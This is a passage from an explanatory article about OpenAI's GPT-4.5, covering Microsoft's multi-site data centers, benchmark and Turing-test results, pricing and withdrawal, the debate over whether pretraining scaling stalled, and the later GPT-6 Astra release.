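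Microsoft began operating the Atlanta site in October 2025 and announced that a dedicated network, the AI WAN (wide area network), connected it to Wisconsin. The company had deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network, some of it new and some acquired years earlier. But on 12 November 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that the first phase in Wisconsin was not yet operational, more than two years after construction began. A second Fairwater was already under construction in Atlanta. The plans for Wisconsin totaled more than 2 gigawatts, but Ontiveros and colleagues did not expect the power lines for all of it before mid-2027. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected the Wisconsin site to be able to complete over 225 training runs of GPT-4's size each month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4.5 took ten times GPT-4's compute, the site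 could then repeat GPT-4.5's training every day and a half.

According to Ontiveros and colleagues, the network's planned speed is more than 300 Tbit/s and could later exceed 10,000 Tbit/s. At 300 Tbit/s, sending the 4-terabyte gradient from the earlier example would take about a tenth of a second. A speed of 10,000 Tbit/s would exceed the 6,000 Tbit/s that each link needed in Epoch AI's hypothetical 23-site run.

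Microsoft's reason for using several sites is that land and power are easier to find in several places than in one. Epoch AI agrees with much of this. In the United States, a request to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for a single very large customer that might go bankrupt. Smaller sites could use existing spare grid capacity. One study that Epoch AI cites found 76 gigawatts of it, provided data centers cut their power use for about 22 hours a year.

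Epoch AI nevertheless expects developers to enlarge single sites before they train across distant ones. Long links add points of failure and complicate checkpoints and scheduling, and a network that crosses state lines needs permits from many authorities. A single campus can also run any training method that works across distant sites, and might be the only place to run a new method that needs much more communication. Epoch AI thinks companies will build individual sites of up to about a gigawatt, and will prefer to spread out once they need more than 10 gigawatts.

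Microsoft built its network well before that point, but other companies have mostly followed the path Epoch AI expects. In Epoch AI's 2026 summary, the largest known AI data center was a single site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic and which has about 1.1 gigawatts of power. OpenAI also turned to a large single campus. Ontiveros and colleagues believe that Microsoft meant to host OpenAI's $100 billion Stargate project in Wisconsin, and that it lost the contract partly because it built too slowly. The work went to Oracle in Abilene, Texas, where construction began in May 2024 and the first machines were running by September 2025.

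## What the model could do and what it showed about scaling

### Results against GPT-4o and the reasoning models

GPT-4.5 answered factual questions far more accurately than GPT-4o, and testers usually preferred its answers, but OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on most hard problems. OpenAI published most of the scores below at launch, and the PersonQA row comes from its system card.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini |
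| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 62.5% | 38.2% | 47% | 15% |
| PersonQA | Facts about people | 78% | 28% | 55% | – |
| MMMLU | General knowledge in many languages | 85.1% | 81.5% | – | 81.1% |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 71.4% | 53.6% | – | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 36.7% | 9.3% | – | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 38.0% | 30.7% | – | 61.0% |
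| SWE-Lancer Diamond | Freelance software jobs | 32.6% | 23.3% | – | 10.8% |

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.5 hallucinated on 37.1% of the questions, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o and 44% for o1. The shares of right and wrong answers imply that GPT-4.5 declined only 0.4% of the questions, while o1 declined 9%. So GPT-4.5 hallucinated less because it knew more of the answers, and it still guessed at nearly everything it didn't know. On PersonQA, its hallucination rate was 19%, compared with 20% for o1 and 52% for GPT-4o.

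OpenAI also asked people to compare answers from GPT-4.5 with answers from GPT-4o, an older and much cheaper model. The participants preferred GPT-4.5 in 57% to 63% of cases, depending on the kind of query.

GPT-4.5 finished 23 points behind o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified but well ahead of it on SWE-Lancer, where much of its success came from judging other people's work. The version of SWE-Lancer in the table, called Diamond, consists of freelance jobs worth $500,800 in all. In some jobs the model writes code, and in others it acts as a manager and picks the best of several proposals. GPT-4.5 solved 20% of the coding jobs and 44% of the management jobs, and the management jobs brought in $144,500 of the $186,125 it earned.

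This pattern follows from how OpenAI trained the models. Pretraining teaches a model facts and turns of phrase, so a larger pretrained model does better on questions whose answers depend on having seen something similar. A competition problem needs a long chain of steps, and one mistake can ruin the answer. GPT-4.5 could write out its steps, but it lacked the reinforcement learning that teaches a reasoning model to notice an error and try another approach. Still, its AIME score was four times GPT-4o's. OpenAI credited such gains to "purely scaling up unsupervised learning". That overstates the role of scaling, because OpenAI had also introduced new post-training methods.

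METR, an organization that tests AI models, had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days. It placed the model's performance between that of GPT-4o and o1, and estimated that the model had a 50% success rate on tasks of about 30 minutes.

### The Turing test

In a Turing test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes one with 284 participants, of whom 126 were undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator messaged both partners at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The preprint covers 1,023 of these games.

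One prompt told the model to play a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. When GPT-4.5 played this persona, interrogators chose it over the real person as the human in 73% of its games. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached 56% with the same prompt. With a minimal prompt, the rates were 36% for GPT-4.5, 38% for Llama, and 21% for GPT-4o. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%.

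The main result held in both groups, at 69% among the students and 76% on Prolific, but it provides little evidence about scale. GPT-4o never received the persona prompt, so we don't know how much GPT-4.5 improved on it in that role, and with the minimal prompt GPT-4.5 did no better than Llama. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so GPT-4.5 benefited from its natural tone, one of its main strengths.

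### Price and withdrawal

OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5. In *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, Willison (2025) compared these prices with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o and $15 and $60 for o1. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens therefore cost 22.5 cents with GPT-4.5 and one cent with GPT-4o.

Large models are expensive to serve because the chips have to read the parameters from memory for every token they generate, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Just holding the model also takes many chips. The hypothetical 2-trillion-parameter model from earlier would fill 2,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so one copy would need at least 25 of them, plus room for users' conversations. OpenAI may also have priced GPT-4.5 well above cost, since it was short of chips and had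 reason to discourage heavy use.

At launch, OpenAI warned that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in its API, the interface other companies' software uses to access its models. Less than seven weeks later, on 14 April 2025, it announced that API access would end on 14 July. A spokesperson said that the new GPT-4.1 offered "similar or improved performance" in key areas at a much lower cost, and that OpenAI wanted to "prioritize building future models", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5, its largest-ever AI model*. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens.

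Some developers were sorry to lose GPT-4.5. VentureBeat reported that Ben Hyak, co-founder of the software company Raindrop.AI, told followers the move was "tragic" and that GPT-4.5 and o3 were the models he used most. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from most of ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. One user on OpenAI's developer forum argued that GPT-5 could not replace GPT-4.5 for writing.

### Did scaling fail?

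Altman said GPT-4.5 was the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person, but warned that it would not excel on benchmarks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of scaling, called the model a "nothing burger". Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, found that everything was a little better in ways that were hard to pinpoint. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" but was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

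These reactions are compatible with the scaling laws, which predict only test loss. In the April 2025 video, the builders described test loss as still falling predictably with scale. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's loss curve, so outsiders have to rely on benchmark scores.

The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by tmychow, used Meta's Llama 3 family to estimate how well GPT-4.5 should score given its compute. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024. Its methods probably changed little in that time, so differences between the models should mostly reflect compute. tmychow fitted the relationship between compute and benchmark scores, then extended it to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the post's estimate for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the fit predicted, or better. A second calculation,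 which started from GPT-4's scores and assumed that methods become four times more efficient each year, gave a similar result.

One reason to doubt the fit is that Meta trained the two smallest models partly to imitate larger ones, so they score well for the compute used to train them directly. This flattens the curve and sets an easier target for GPT-4.5. A reader of the post also pointed out that post-training had improved since GPT-4 and may have become more focused on the benchmarks. Nobody can separate the effect of those changes from the effect of scale without the underlying pretrained models.

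Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate, described earlier, puts GPT-4.5 at only three times GPT-4's compute instead of ten. But the method's errors are sometimes larger than that gap, so the benchmarks aren't good evidence that scaling stopped working, though they don't rule out a moderate shortfall from the expected gains.

### Why users may notice little when the loss falls

The 2020 scaling-law paper found that loss falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by

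10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89.

A model with a loss of 2 bits per token typically gives the correct token a probability of 25%. A tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss to 1.78 bits and raises the typical probability to 29%. Researchers can easily measure that difference on a large body of text, but users judge whole answers rather than the probabilities of individual tokens.

Suppose the new model makes 15% fewer mistakes at each step of a task, and that a task succeeds only if every step is right. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same improvement can look very different:

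| Task | Success per step, old model | Success per step, new model | Whole task, old model | Whole task, new model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One easy step | 98% | 98.3% | 98% | 98.3% |
| Ten moderate steps | 93% | 94% | 48% | 54% |
| Thirty hard steps | 80% | 83% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Users would notice the improvement only on questions of medium difficulty, because they would see no change on easy ones and both models would fail at very hard ones. A reasoning model can do much better on the hard problems because it can go back and correct a step.

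The drop in loss may also come from text that few users care about. A model that learns thousands of obscure facts will predict internet text better and score higher on SimpleQA without getting better at programming.

Timing also made the gain harder to see. tmychow attributes the disappointment mainly to the many models OpenAI released between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Users compared GPT-4.5 with the latest GPT-4o and with o1, which already included two years of other improvements. Few compared it with the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which would have best isolated the effect of a larger training run.

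### Coding, cost and the supply of data

Even if GPT-4.5 followed the scaling laws, it was probably a poor use of money in early 2025. Of the tasks it did badly, coding was the most valuable. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and that this was "a big disaster" for OpenAI. This is an outsider's belief about OpenAI's view, but it is consistent with press reports from late 2024.

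GPT-4.5's output could cost less per answer than o1's, despite a higher price per token. Reasoning models like o1 write many more tokens per answer, and OpenAI bills for the hidden ones too. GPT-4.5 cost $150 per million output tokens, 2.5 times as much as o1, so its output was cheaper whenever o1 needed more than 2.5 times as many tokens to answer the same question. This is why tmychow expected large pretrained models to return, since a model that knows more can reach an answer in fewer steps. But the lower cost only helps when the larger model gets the answer right, and GPT-4.5 got most competition mathematics problems wrong.

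GPT-4.5's builders said in the April 2025 video that data was replacing compute as the limit on OpenAI's best models. The Chinchilla rule explains the shift, since ten times the compute calls for about √10, or 3.2, times as much text. If GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, as outsiders estimate, the next half step of ten times the compute would need about 41 trillion, and a full step of a hundred times would need 130 trillion. The supply of good text does not grow that fast. GPT-4.5 also learned from no later text than GPT-4o, since both models' knowledge ended in October 2023.

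The scaling laws assume that data grows along with the model, so a data limit is consistent with them. When data is limited, buying more chips will bring smaller gains unless researchers find new data or learn to get more from what they have.

Other companies' large models also disappointed. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly beating the best rival models. Transformer writes that xAI's Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Weaker training methods at xAI may explain that result, so these cases don't isolate the effect of scale either.

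### Why GPT-5 used less compute

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. In September 2025, Epoch AI attributed this to new returns from post-training. Until about a year earlier, most developers used around a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Reasoning methods then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example, a model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now be trained with $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training.

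OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt huge numbers of problems, which is slow and expensive with a very large model, and OpenAI needed many experiments to learn what worked. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably cost more in total than developing GPT-4.5.

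OpenAI also had too few chips to scale pretraining much further. By one estimate, it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI needed the same chips to serve its users and run experiments.

Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training could not keep using so little compute. One estimate was that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. Starting from a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months, and further increases would then substantially raise total training compute.

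### Whether larger pretraining runs came back

In November 2025, SemiAnalysis published *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), which made the widely repeated claim that after GPT-4o, released in May 2024, OpenAI had completed no successful full-scale pretraining run that it "broadly deployed for a new frontier model". People who leave out the quoted words imply that OpenAI had finished no large run at all, which GPT-4.5 disproves. The full claim is defensible because OpenAI released GPT-4.5 only as a preview, which it soon withdrew, and the model's system card at first said it was not a frontier model. *TPUv7* makes a case for Google's chips, on which Google had just trained Gemini 3, and offers no evidence about what had gone wrong at OpenAI.

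Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Fortune (2025) that same month, "There's no bend in the scaling laws." He was defending enormous spending on data centers, so his word alone is weak evidence. By the following summer, SemiAnalysis had changed its assessment. According to a July 2026 note quoted in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model, codenamed Doug.

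OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its training run was the company's largest so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the chips as Grace Blackwell GPUs and said 400,000 were planned for what comes next.

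Epoch AI's forecast therefore looks right. A Grace Blackwell GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, 100,000 of them would perform 10²⁰ operations per second. They would pass the midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5's training compute, 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in about a month and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days. Josh You had expected no new pretraining run of that size before 2027. It is unclear from Astra whether he was wrong, because OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted.

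OpenAI also has not said how much of the compute went into pretraining. When asked in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* whether Astra was a new pretrained model, Brockman declined to discuss its internal details. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists Astra's size as undisclosed and its knowledge cutoff as April 2026. Such a recent cutoff suggests that OpenAI did at least some new pretraining, but it doesn't show how much.

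Astra outscored its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the margin varied by benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 97.6% against 83.0% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.9% against 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. The same page shows almost no difference on a broad index from Artificial Analysis, 61.2 against 60.9. OpenAI credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together, so these results show that a much larger run produced a better model, but not how much larger pretraining contributed.

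Astra was also much cheaper than GPT-4.5. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the output price was a third of GPT-4.5's. Newer hardware may explain part of the difference. One rack of 72 Grace Blackwell GPUs has more than 13,000 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold several copies of the 2-trillion-parameter model that would fill 25 H100s. OpenAI planned to give Astra to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan within days of launch.
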